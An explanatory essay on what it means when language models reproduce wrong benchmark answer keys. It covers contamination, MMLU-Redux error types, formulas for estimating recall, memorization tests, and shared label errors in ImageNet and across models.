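# What it shows when language models reproduce wrong benchmark answers

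## What a wrong answer key can reveal about a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score language models. Each question comes with an answer that the benchmark's makers have recorded as correct, called the gold label or key. A grading program compares the model's answers with the gold labels, and the score is the share that match.

People write answer keys or assemble them from older datasets, and some of the recorded answers are false. In an audit, experts, annotators or other models work through the questions again and compare their results with the recorded answers. A recorded answer that an audit has shown to be false is a wrong key. A model's answer that agrees with a wrong key is a wrong-key match, and the grading program marks it correct.

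Such matches are interesting because benchmarks have a second weakness, contamination, which is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, where benchmark questions circulate, often with their answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to two students who cannot be distinguished by their scores, because both got 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after looking at the answer key. The training data may contain the test item itself, the document from which someone wrote the item, a later report of an outcome that the item asks the model to predict, or many problems built to the same template. The paper adds a leak that involves no training, in which a model with tools finds the answers during the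 test. Keeping the test set private prevents only the leak of the item itself. A wrong key is best suited to exposing that same leak, since a false answer often appears only in the key.

### One question with two keys

Suppose a benchmark includes this question: "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. How many minutes does the journey take?" The answer key correctly lists 205. A model that calculates the difference will answer 205, but so will a model that saw the question in training and repeats the stored answer, so their responses don't show which one did the calculation.

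Now suppose that whoever wrote the key made a subtraction error, counted four hours and 25 minutes instead of three hours and 25 minutes, and recorded 265. The model that calculates still gives 205 and loses the point, while the model that repeats the key gives 265 and gains it. The true answer and the recorded answer differ only when the key is wrong, so only then can a response show which of them the model followed.

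A model is truth-tracking when its answer would change if the truth were different, and string-tracking when its answer would change if the recorded answer text were different. Both definitions describe what a model would do under changed conditions, and each suggests an experiment.

To test for truth-tracking, an experimenter holds the recorded answer fixed and varies the truth. The time between 9:40 and 13:05 cannot change, so here she has to edit the question. If she changes the departure time to 9:50, a truth-tracking model answers 195, while a string-tracking model still gives the stored 205. To test for string-tracking, she leaves the question alone and changes the key, replacing 205 with 265 in the training data. She then trains the model and checks whether its answer changes to match.

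Editing the published key after training changes the score but not the model, which gives auditors an easy check on memorization. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes this check for a task in which models pick the right dictionary sense of a word. Once experts correct a label, a model that memorized the old one should keep giving it and start to lose points.

A wrong key is a rough version of the experiment on the training data, one that somebody carried out by accident. It has no control group, because nobody trained a second copy of the model on the right label. It also bears on single answers. The same model may calculate on most questions and recite on a few, so "truth-tracking" and "string-tracking" describe how it handles a given question and are poor labels for the model as a whole. (Truth-tracking is a close relative of sensitivity, the philosopher Robert Nozick's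 condition that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false.)

### Explanations of a wrong-key match

If a model answers 265, it may have recalled the key, made the key-writer's mistake independently, or guessed. Or the auditors may be wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared 114 models on seven benchmarks, four of which test whether a model can pick the better of several responses. They found what looks like recall in one reward model (a model that scores responses by how good people would find them), Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B. It matched 78% of the labels that their method had detected as wrong, while its peers matched 38%. The peers' rate is within the 25% to 50% range expected from blind guessing, since three of the four preference benchmarks offer two options and the other offers four. The developers of Skywork's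 model had trained it on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which overlap with the material the benchmarks draw from.

Land and Bikel do not conclude that the answer key was in the training data. Developers might instead have adjusted their data and chosen model versions to score well on the benchmark, which would let the key influence a model without appearing in its training data. Land and Bikel note that responses alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Their identification of wrong labels may also contain errors, because they relied on a language model, GPT-5.4, to weigh other models' judgments about which labels were wrong.

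A model can make the same mistake as an answer key even if the key never leaked. The slip that produces 265 is an ordinary one, and a model may make it for much the same reason that a person does. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged every question on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key, and then used an automated verifier to check 998 of the flagged keys. The verifier found 238 of them wrong and 653 right. If the verifier is right about those 653, at least half of the models gave the same false answer in each case. If an annotator had mistakenly recorded those answers as correct, the models would have matched the wrong keys without seeing them.

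The probability that a model matches a wrong answer key by chance depends on the question format. A model that guesses among four options will match it a quarter of the time, but a model that has to write out a number will almost never match a wrong key such as 265.

An audit can also be mistaken about which answers in a key are wrong, and a model that matches the key in those cases has simply answered correctly. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had three language models re-judge suspect labels in a test set of human preferences. One of the three judged 191 labels wrong, but only 118 labels were judged wrong by at least two models, and 38 by all three. Preference labels are an extreme case because they depend partly on taste, but most of the initial flags in the cybersecurity audit, before someone checked them, were also wrong.

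How strongly a match suggests recall depends on the baseline match rate, *b*, which is how often a model that never saw a wrong key would agree with it through chance or shared error. If a model that remembers a key always gives it, a match is 1/*b* times as probable from that model as from one that never saw the key. With invented numbers, if unexposed models give 265 in 5% of cases, the ratio is 20, and a single match is fairly good evidence of recall. If the mistake is so easy to make that half of them make it, the ratio falls to 2. For a right key, the baseline is the model's ordinary accuracy. If that is 90%, the ratio is about 1.1, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of recall.

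### The precedent in textual criticism

Editors of ancient and medieval texts have used shared errors since the nineteenth century to work out how manuscripts are related, because they seldom have the author's original, only copies of copies. The method is named after the German classicist Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), although many scholars built it, and Paul Maas (1880–1964) made it almost algorithmic in a 1927 manual. Paolo Chiesa explains the principle in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). When several manuscripts contain the same mistake, one copyist probably made it and the others inherited it. A shared correct reading doesn't prove a connection, because several copyists may each have transcribed accurately.

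Chiesa's worked example is Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts in St. Gallen, London and Valenciennes. The St. Gallen copy has *ac talibus* ("and such") where the other two have *actibus*, which makes no sense in the sentence. Two scribes are unlikely to have made the same nonsensical error independently, so the London and Valenciennes manuscripts must share an ancestor that contained it. Both also have *nimium* ("a lot") where Seneca wrote the rarer word *mimum*, a kind of stage farce. Chiesa draws no conclusion from that agreement alone, because any scribe might replace an unfamiliar word with a common one that looks like it.

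So an error is good evidence if copyists are unlikely to make it independently and cannot easily correct it. Maas called such errors *Leitfehler*, by analogy with the index fossils of palaeontology, according to the University of Helsinki's *Leitfehler*, an entry in a lexicon of the field. Some scholars doubt that the distinction between these and other errors is absolute. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* describes attempts to weight errors by how strongly they suggest kinship, much like asking for a baseline match rate. In the railway question, 265 is like *nimium*. If a clerical accident had put 731 in the key, that error would be like *actibus*, and a model's answer of 731 would be good evidence that it had been exposed to the key.

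The London and Valenciennes texts both descend from a third manuscript, and neither scribe copied from the other's. A model and an answer key can likewise share an earlier source. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, unchanged in later benchmarks that reused the items. A model that gives one of these inherited wrong answers may have trained on the older dataset and not on the newer benchmark.

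Textual critics run the inference in the other direction as well. If one manuscript has an error that no scribe could have repaired by conjecture, and a second manuscript lacks it, then the second does not descend from the first; the University of Helsinki's *Error, separative* gives this as Maas's rule. It carries over badly to models. A model that had seen 265 in training could still work out 205, so a right answer against a wrong key does not clear it of contamination. There is a deeper difference too. Every surviving manuscript of Seneca is a copy of something, and the editor only has to ask of what. A model's answer may not be a copy at all, which makes independent error a much more serious rival for someone studying models than for someone studying scribes. (Textual critics have their own use of the word "contamination", for a scribe's mixing of two or more manuscripts. It has nothing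 to do with training data.)

### False keys and faulty questions

Recent audits have found many errors in benchmarks, but only some of them are wrong answer keys. On 12 June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by specialists. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had estimated that about a third of the problems had fatal errors, based on an AI-assisted review that people had not yet finished checking. Such totals can include problems whose recorded answers are not wrong, because the error may be in the question.

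Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) distinguished badly written questions from wrong answer keys in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They re-checked samples of fifteen older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions with as few label errors and ambiguities as possible. In fourteen of the samples, which had 3,062 questions in all, they threw out 310 questions as badly written and gave new answers to only 26. (The fifteenth, a set of questions about pictures, needed new labels throughout.) About 11% of the questions were therefore faulty, but fewer than 1% were sound questions with a wrong key.

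One wrong key comes from SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic word problems. The question states that someone has 14 bags of cookies and 28 cookies in total, and asks for the number of bags. The key is 2 instead of 14, presumably because the writer meant to ask how many cookies each bag held. A model that guessed at the intended question would also answer 2, so agreement with the key would be weak evidence of recall.

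The discarded questions fail in other ways. One from GSM8K mentions ten cattle stalls and later refers to the twenty stalls. Another asks whether a baby is wearing socks, but the photograph doesn't make this clear. An exam question about a curve omits the curve's equations. None of these questions has a true answer that the key could contradict. Both answers about the socks are defensible, so a model that has never seen the key will often agree with it.

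A question may also have several right answers, only one of which is in the key. A model that gives that answer is correct, so the match is not evidence of a shared or inherited error. But if there are very many right answers, repeated matches with the exact one in the key would still suggest that the model is tracking the recorded string.

Grading can also make a correct answer look wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks and found cases in which both the key and the model were right. For the tension in a rope, one model gave P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program awarded zero. The physicists separated such grader errors from benchmark errors, which include incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. They retained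 116 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark. Neither that reduction nor Epoch AI's 42% is a count of wrong reference answers.

How auditors choose questions to check matters as much as how they classify them. Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question only if at least one model had disagreed with its key, so they would have missed any wrong key that every model reproduced. They acknowledge that their error counts are lower bounds for this reason. On four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions where the grader had failed every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, so the runs they audited can hardly contain a wrong-key match by that model. The cybersecurity auditors also skipped questions where most models agreed with the key. These filters are efficient for finding bad labels, but they discard the items on which contamination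 would be easiest to see. A count of wrong-key matches therefore has to start from an audit that re-checked the keys regardless of how models had answered.

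## MMLU scores on questions with wrong keys

MMLU-Redux is an audit of this kind, covering MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students helped compile the questions from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 questions at random from each subject, so models' answers did not affect the selection, and had 14 experts re-annotate all 5,700.

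Gema and colleagues, who published the paper at the NAACL conference in 2025, also compared models' scores on faulty and sound questions. They found surprisingly high scores on faulty questions in two subjects and suggested memorization as a possible reason. But very few of the faulty questions in those subjects have wrong keys.

### Five kinds of error

The annotators first judged whether a question and its options were clear. If so, they worked out how many of the options were correct, and if only one was, they compared it with the key. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty, weighting each subject by its size. The total is made up of five types:

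- 2.47% are unclear questions, such as one that refers to "equation 16" without printing it.
- 0.44% have unclear options, mostly because the compilers' software garbled them, for instance by splitting one option into two.
- 0.62% have no correct option. Sometimes the compilers dropped the right answer when they cut five options to four.
- 1.54% have more than one correct option.
- 1.42% have a wrong key: one option is correct, but the key lists another.

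A model can match a wrong key only on questions of the last type, which make up about a fifth of the faulty questions. The subject counts add up to 107 wrong keys. About half are in two subjects, Virology with 33 and College Chemistry with 21. Virology also has the most faulty questions overall, 57 out of 100.

The annotators searched online for the source of each question and considered the answer given there, but they relied on their own expertise for the final decision. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on five subjects using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a question was faulty, kappa was 1.0 in Formal Logic, 0.95 in College Chemistry and 0.67 in Virology. Professional Law, one of the two subjects with the surprising scores, was not among the five. The paper describes law as a field where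 there is often no definitive right answer, so some of the annotators' verdicts there may be debatable.

### Two questions from the audit

The key for one Virology question gives sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. A model with some knowledge of public health should choose this option less often than blind guessing would, so choosing it would be some evidence that the model recalled the key.

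When a model reproduces a wrong key, the error might show where it had seen the answer. Many of the wrong Virology keys belong to easy questions, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when the compilers extracted the material, mostly from the student resources of the textbook *Human Virology*. If they are right, the textbook's own answers are correct, and a model that had memorized them would contradict MMLU's key. Only a model that had seen MMLU or a copy of it would have learned the false answer.

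A different problem affects a Formal Logic question whose key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but treats F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong. The symbol ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so both formulas mean that F and L are true and C is false. Gema and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent. A model that solves the question correctly but picks between the two at random will match the key half the time.

A model may well prefer one formula to the other, though. Some logic textbooks let ∧ join only two formulas at a time, which makes the version without brackets ungrammatical. A model that has learned this rule will choose the keyed formula, perhaps for the same reason as the question's author. Its answer is correct, and matching the key is little evidence that the model recalled it.

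### Scores on the faulty questions

Gema and colleagues took models' answers from HELM, a public leaderboard, and graded them against MMLU's original keys. They plotted each model's scores on all the questions, on the sound questions and on the faulty questions. They did this for all subjects together and for seven subjects with many errors.

Models generally scored lower on the faulty questions, as one would expect if they worked out answers that differed from the keys. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, however, they scored similarly or higher on the faulty questions. Gema and colleagues reason that a model should not be able to match the original key on a faulty question, so these scores "may be evidence of memorisation" during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

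This reasoning suits questions with wrong keys, provided that one allows for chance and shared mistakes. The annotators' counts for the seven subjects show how many of the faulty questions are of that type:

| Subject | Faulty (of 100) | Unclear question or options | No correct option | Several correct options | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 33 |
| Logical Fallacies | 26 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
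| College Chemistry | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Professional Law | 18 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Business Ethics | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal Logic | 13 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Human Aging | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Professional Law has two wrong keys among its 18 faulty questions, and Formal Logic has one among its 13. A model could contradict all three keys and still score 16 out of 18 in law and 12 out of 13 in logic. In Virology and College Chemistry, where wrong keys are common, scores fell as usual. Models may still have recalled some keys in those subjects, but if they had memorized MMLU's keys wholesale, the effect should have been largest there.

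Models can also match the key on the other types of faulty question without having seen the key. One item in Logical Fallacies gives only the argument that Timothy is inedible because he is spoiled and spoiled things are inedible. The compilers left out the instruction to name the fallacy, but a model can probably infer the task from the options. In a Professional Accounting question, the correct result is $241,843 and the keyed option is $242,000. A model that calculates correctly will choose the keyed option because it is close enough.

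Questions with several correct options don't fully explain the high scores. A model with no preference among the correct options would match the key on at most about half of the two-answer questions, so its score should drop. To score as high as they did, models must have tended to prefer the keyed option. They may have memorized it, or picked it as the better of two defensible answers, as the question's author did. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

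The result could also be due to chance. With 18 questions, each one is worth more than five percentage points, and a model that matches the key 70% of the time in the long run will usually score between 50% and 90%. The range is wider for the 13 logic questions. Testing several models doesn't help much, because they all answered the same few questions and tend to make similar choices.

The number of wrong keys each model matched can't be worked out from the published scores. College Chemistry should be the easiest case, because it has exactly 100 questions and the annotators checked them all. Subtracting a model's correct answers on the 75 sound questions from its total should give its matches on the 25 faulty ones. But the paper gives GPT-4 Turbo a score of 0.53 on all the questions, or 53 matches, and 0.76 on the sound ones, or 57 matches. A model can't match more keys on 75 of the questions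 than on all 100, so these figures can't all describe the same set of answers. GPT-4's scores in Human Sexuality, 0.91 on all questions and 0.43 on the sound ones, are just as hard to reconcile.

### Estimating recall from the match rate

A better test would use only the questions with wrong keys and subtract the matches that would have happened anyway. The calculation needs three quantities:

- *m* is the share of questions on which the model recalls the key and gives it as its answer.
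- *a* is the model's accuracy without recall, which is how often it picks the truly correct option when it has to work out the answer.
- *s* is the share of its mistakes that land on the keyed option.

The model matches the key on every question it recalls, which contributes *m* to the match rate. It works out the remaining 1 − *m*. It gets a share 1 − *a* of these wrong, and a share *s* of those mistakes agree with the key. The match rate *r* is therefore

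*r* = *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)*s*.

The product (1 − *a*)*s* is the baseline match rate, *b*. Solving for *m* gives

*m* = (*r* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Suppose a model matches 30% of the wrong keys, and 60% of its mistakes are the keyed option. If its accuracy without recall is 90%, the baseline is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and *m*, the estimated share of keys it recalled, is (0.30 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06), or about 0.26. If its accuracy without recall is 50%, the baseline is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which accounts for all the matches, and *m* is zero.

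The same match rate is thus much better evidence of recall in a strong model than in a weak one. At 90% accuracy, the baseline is at most 10%, and *m* is still about 0.22 even if every mistake lands on the keyed option. At 50% accuracy, *m* depends heavily on *s*. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the three incorrect options, *s* is one third and *m* is 0.16 instead of zero.

The likely value of *s* depends on how the key became wrong. Gema and colleagues mention cases where the source gives B as the answer but MMLU lists C. For a clerical error like this, *s* should be near one third, and for a tempting mistake it will be higher. Stronger models may not always have lower baselines. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that higher-capacity models agreed with wrong labels more often than simpler ones.

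Accuracy without recall is difficult to measure. An analyst might use the model's score on sound questions in the same subject, but recall will have raised that score as well. Call the observed score *A*. If the model recalls the same share *m* of the sound questions, it makes a mistake only when it neither recalls the answer nor works it out, so 1 − *A* = (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*). Putting this into the equation for *r* gives a simpler formula:

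*m* = *r* − (1 − *A*)*s*.

With an observed score of 90%, the estimate in the first example falls from 0.26 to 0.24. This correction is small, but it grows with the amount of recall. Both formulas assume that questions with wrong keys are as difficult as those with correct keys. That seems reasonable for clerical errors, but a question that was too hard for the person who wrote the key may also be unusually hard for a model. In that case *a* is too high, and so is the estimate of recall.

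The small number of wrong keys limits the precision. If a model matched 10 of the 33 wrong Virology keys, its underlying match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%. With *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6, *m* would then lie between 0.12 and 0.44. The same match rate over all 107 wrong keys in MMLU-Redux would narrow the range of *m* to about 0.17 to 0.35. Professional Law has two wrong keys, so the only possible match rates are 0%, 50% and 100%.

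No one appears to have published a question-by-question count of how often models' answers match the wrong keys in MMLU-Redux. Such a count should be feasible because the dataset lists each question's original key and error type and has a field for the annotators' corrected answer. Someone with a model's individual answers could count how many match the correct option, the wrong key and each of the other two options. If the model chooses the wrong key far more often than the other incorrect options, it is either recalling the key or making an easy mistake.

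Later researchers have used the labels for other purposes. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), for example, used them to test automatic methods of finding flawed questions. The methods caught only two to four of the nine faulty questions in a set of 373.

Land and Bikel came closest to such a count, but they did not include MMLU. Their one suspicious reward model stood out only on preference benchmarks. On factual multiple-choice questions, they found that reward models agreed with wrong keys no more often than other models did.

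### Completing a question from its opening words

Other tests look for memorization of the question itself. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off mathematics problems partway through and had models continue the text. One problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question in its exact original wording, which asks whether 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different problem, about divisors. Nothing in the opening words points to 2²⁴, so the Qwen model's continuation is very hard to explain unless the problem was in its training data.

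Wu and colleagues repeated this across several benchmarks. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. The Qwen model also completed 20% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none of the 2025 problems. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, neither model completed any. If such problems were simply predictable, the Qwen model should have completed some of the newer ones too.

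The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is less direct evidence that Qwen had stored the answers, because a model that has restored the missing part of a problem can then solve it in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues found coherent chains of reasoning in the responses they inspected, and they suspect that the training data included worked solutions. Completing a problem's text shows only that a model has memorized the question, not whether it recalled the answer or calculated it.

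Wrong keys could help to distinguish recall from shared mistakes. If a model matches wrong keys through recall, it should do so more often on questions it can complete than on those it can't. There is no obvious reason to expect this pattern from shared mistakes.

A failure to complete a question is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues gave the Qwen and Llama models bare text, without the formatting that marks a message in a chat, so the models continued it. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a Korean exam benchmark with images, gave three newer chat models the first 35% of each question, sometimes with the exam's name and year as a hint, and found that they usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation. The paper takes this as a lack of strong evidence for memorization, but the models may still have seen the questions.

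Exposure doesn't always affect the score either. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for questions from six benchmarks. Models generally did significantly better on the contaminated questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU. In the formula above, *m* measures how often a model recalls a key and gives it, which may be much less than the share of questions in the training data.

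### Guessing a hidden wrong option

MMLU's multiple-choice format allows another test, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023. The experimenter hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply the missing text. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but has little basis for guessing which wrong option the question's author made up. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI's models reproduced the hidden MMLU options exactly more than half the time.

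Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, repeated the test with six newer models and 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They hid one option, showed each model the question and the other options, and told it which option was correct. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases and produced at least half of its words in 45.8%. In a second test, the models had to fill in a word missing from the question. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a question as memorized if a model passed either test, and on average 72.5% of questions met that criterion.

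That figure is almost certainly too high. The baseline for the missing word was random guessing from a whole vocabulary, which would succeed about 0.002% of the time. But any competent reader can fill in a missing word from context, so success isn't evidence that the model has seen the sentence before. Wrong options are often predictable too. If the three visible options are "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", the fourth is obvious. Exact matches on longer and more distinctive options would be much better evidence, but the averages don't separate them. A fair baseline would come from new questions in the same style, which no model could have seen.

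DeepSeek-R1's results suggest a problem with the scoring. The model never reproduced a hidden option or missing word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. In another experiment in the paper, it answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, while the other five models scored between 52.9% and 83.3%. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual, "distributed" form of memorization. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers and the scoring program didn't extract the answers properly. A long passage would rarely match the hidden text exactly but would often contain half of its words.

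Reddy M and Karmakar estimated that contamination raised scores by between 3 and 5.4 percentage points, depending on the field. They did not measure the increase directly, but calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the share of questions they had found online and then by a fixed factor of 0.4.

In an experiment that included Professional Law, they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from six subjects to describe key terms indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy on the law questions fell from 63.5% to 43.7%, as one would expect if models had been relying on familiar wording. But there were only about 17 law questions, and an indirect description can make a legal problem harder or even change its answer. The paper also gives two figures for average accuracy on the original questions, 61.5% in one table and 66.0% in another. The result gives some reason to suspect that models had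 memorized law questions from MMLU, but it can't show that they had memorized the keys.

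## Shared mistakes where no answers leaked

The memorization tests can suggest that a model has seen a benchmark, but they don't measure how often it would have matched the wrong answers without seeing them. Image classification is better for measuring this because researchers know that the standard networks train on a benchmark's training images and labels, not on its test labels. If such a network gives the recorded answer for a mislabelled test image, it has not memorized that answer.

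In 2021, before chatbots became the main subject of benchmarking, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller presented the best-known evidence of this kind in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### Label errors in ten datasets

They audited six image datasets, three text datasets and one dataset of sound clips. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first had a machine-learning model predict the class of each example. The model had not trained on that example, so it couldn't just repeat the recorded label. A method called confident learning then counted how often the model was unusually confident in a class other than the recorded one, and used the counts to estimate how many labels were wrong. It flagged that number of examples, starting with those where the model's confidence in another class most exceeded its confidence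 in the recorded one.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where workers judged only a sample. They could choose the recorded label, the model's label, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded label, it counted as an error. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags.

| Dataset | Content | Estimated label errors |
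|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photos, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | forum posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photos, 256 classes | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photos, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photos, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 10.12% |

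The average error rate is 3.3%. As in MMLU, only some of the errors are wrong answer keys. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as its test set, but a majority agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428 of them. For the rest, they decided that the original and suggested labels both fitted, decided that neither did, or failed to agree.

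The flags also missed many errors. Experts later checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, one from each class, and found a clearly wrong label on 3.2% of them. At that rate, the 44,560 unflagged images would contain about 1,400 more wrong labels, roughly as many as the audit found. Using a model to flag errors tends to miss wrong labels that match models' predictions, so the audit probably understates how often networks reproduce wrong labels.

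### Scores on the mislabelled images

Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 ready-made networks on the 1,428 ImageNet images that had a corrected label. Grading the networks' answers against the corrected labels instead of the original ones almost reversed their ranking. NASNet-large fell from first place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first.

| Network | Matched the original label | Matched the corrected label | Share of misses that matched the original label |
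|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% | 51% |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 58% |

The last column follows from the other two. ResNet-50, for example, missed the corrected label on 26.3% of the images and gave the original label on 13.5%, which is about half of its misses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a network that missed at random would give the original label about once in a thousand misses. These networks gave it in 37% to 58% of their misses, although the test labels were not in their training data.

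The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, though the comparison covered only 18 images. VGG-11, which has 11 layers, matched five of the original labels (27.8%) and 12 of the corrected ones (66.7%). The 19-layer VGG-19 matched nine of the original labels (50%) and seven of the corrected ones (38.9%).

Wrong labels are too rare to change the rankings on the complete benchmarks. Once the disputed images are removed, 2.9% of the ImageNet test set is clearly mislabelled. ResNet-50 stays ahead of ResNet-18 until that share reaches about 9%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 would overtake VGG-19 if the share of mislabelled images rose by five percentage points.

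Larger networks were not always more prone to the annotators' errors. ResNet-34 did about as well as ResNet-50 on both sets of labels, so most of the contrast within the ResNet family comes from ResNet-18. AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, came last on the corrected labels. The test built by Northcutt and colleagues may also have favoured networks similar to the model that flagged suspected errors. Each corrected label was that model's first choice, which workers then approved, and for ImageNet the model was a ResNet-50.

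### How a network learns the annotators' mistakes

ImageNet's makers typed the name of each class into image search engines and asked workers whether the resulting pictures showed that class. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) explains how this produces systematic errors. A worker who sees a school bus with the single suggestion "passenger car" may well accept it, because "school bus" isn't offered as an alternative.

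The training and test images went through the same labeling procedure. If workers accepted "passenger car" for many yellow buses in the training set, a network with enough capacity can learn to give yellow buses that label. It will then give the same wrong label to an unseen yellow bus in the test set.

Such a network's answer on that image depends on how the annotators labelled the training set, so it is neither truth-tracking nor string-tracking there. The answer would probably change if someone relabelled the training buses and trained the network again, but changing the test label would have no effect because the network never saw it.

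Beyer and colleagues found direct evidence that networks learn labelling habits. They had people list all the acceptable labels for each image and calculated the score a network would get by choosing among those labels at random. For images that ImageNet labels "desktop computer", that score is 29.9%, because most of them also show a monitor and a keyboard. Two of the best networks of the time scored 71.1%, so they had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's procedure tends to record. VGG16, an older network, scored 60%. On some other classes, such as "swing" and "cucumber", VGG16 scored below random choice and the newer networks scored above it.

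*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports a similar result. More than a fifth of ImageNet's images contain objects from several classes, and networks pick the class recorded as the label much more often than they would by chance. In both studies the recorded label is usually one of several correct answers, so a network that matches it is usually not reproducing an error. But a network that can learn annotators' preferences among correct labels can presumably also learn which incorrect labels they accept.

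In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. With the new labels, scores rose by at most 1.2% for supervised networks, which learn from labelled training images, and by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models, which can take images as input. This is again what one would expect if the supervised networks had been earning points by matching wrong labels. However, the annotators consulted multimodal models' predictions while checking their work, which may have biased the new labels towards those models.

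Northcutt and colleagues did not establish why larger networks matched more of the wrong labels. They suggest that the networks may have learned annotators' errors, or that developers may have chosen designs and settings that scored well on the original test labels. In the second case, the test labels could influence a network without being in its training data, as Land and Bikel suggested for reward models. A third possibility is that larger networks are more sensitive to any difference between the training labels and the corrected test labels.

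### How often language models make the same mistake

Most language models learn mainly from general text rather than from examples labelled by a benchmark's annotators. They can still pick up the misconceptions that lead people to write wrong answer keys, because the same misconceptions appear in that text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. HELM had 71 models' answers to all of MMLU, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

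On HELM, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree in a third of cases. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. The rate exceeded chance for 97.5% of pairs on HELM and for every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the models' differences from human ratings were also correlated.

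Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

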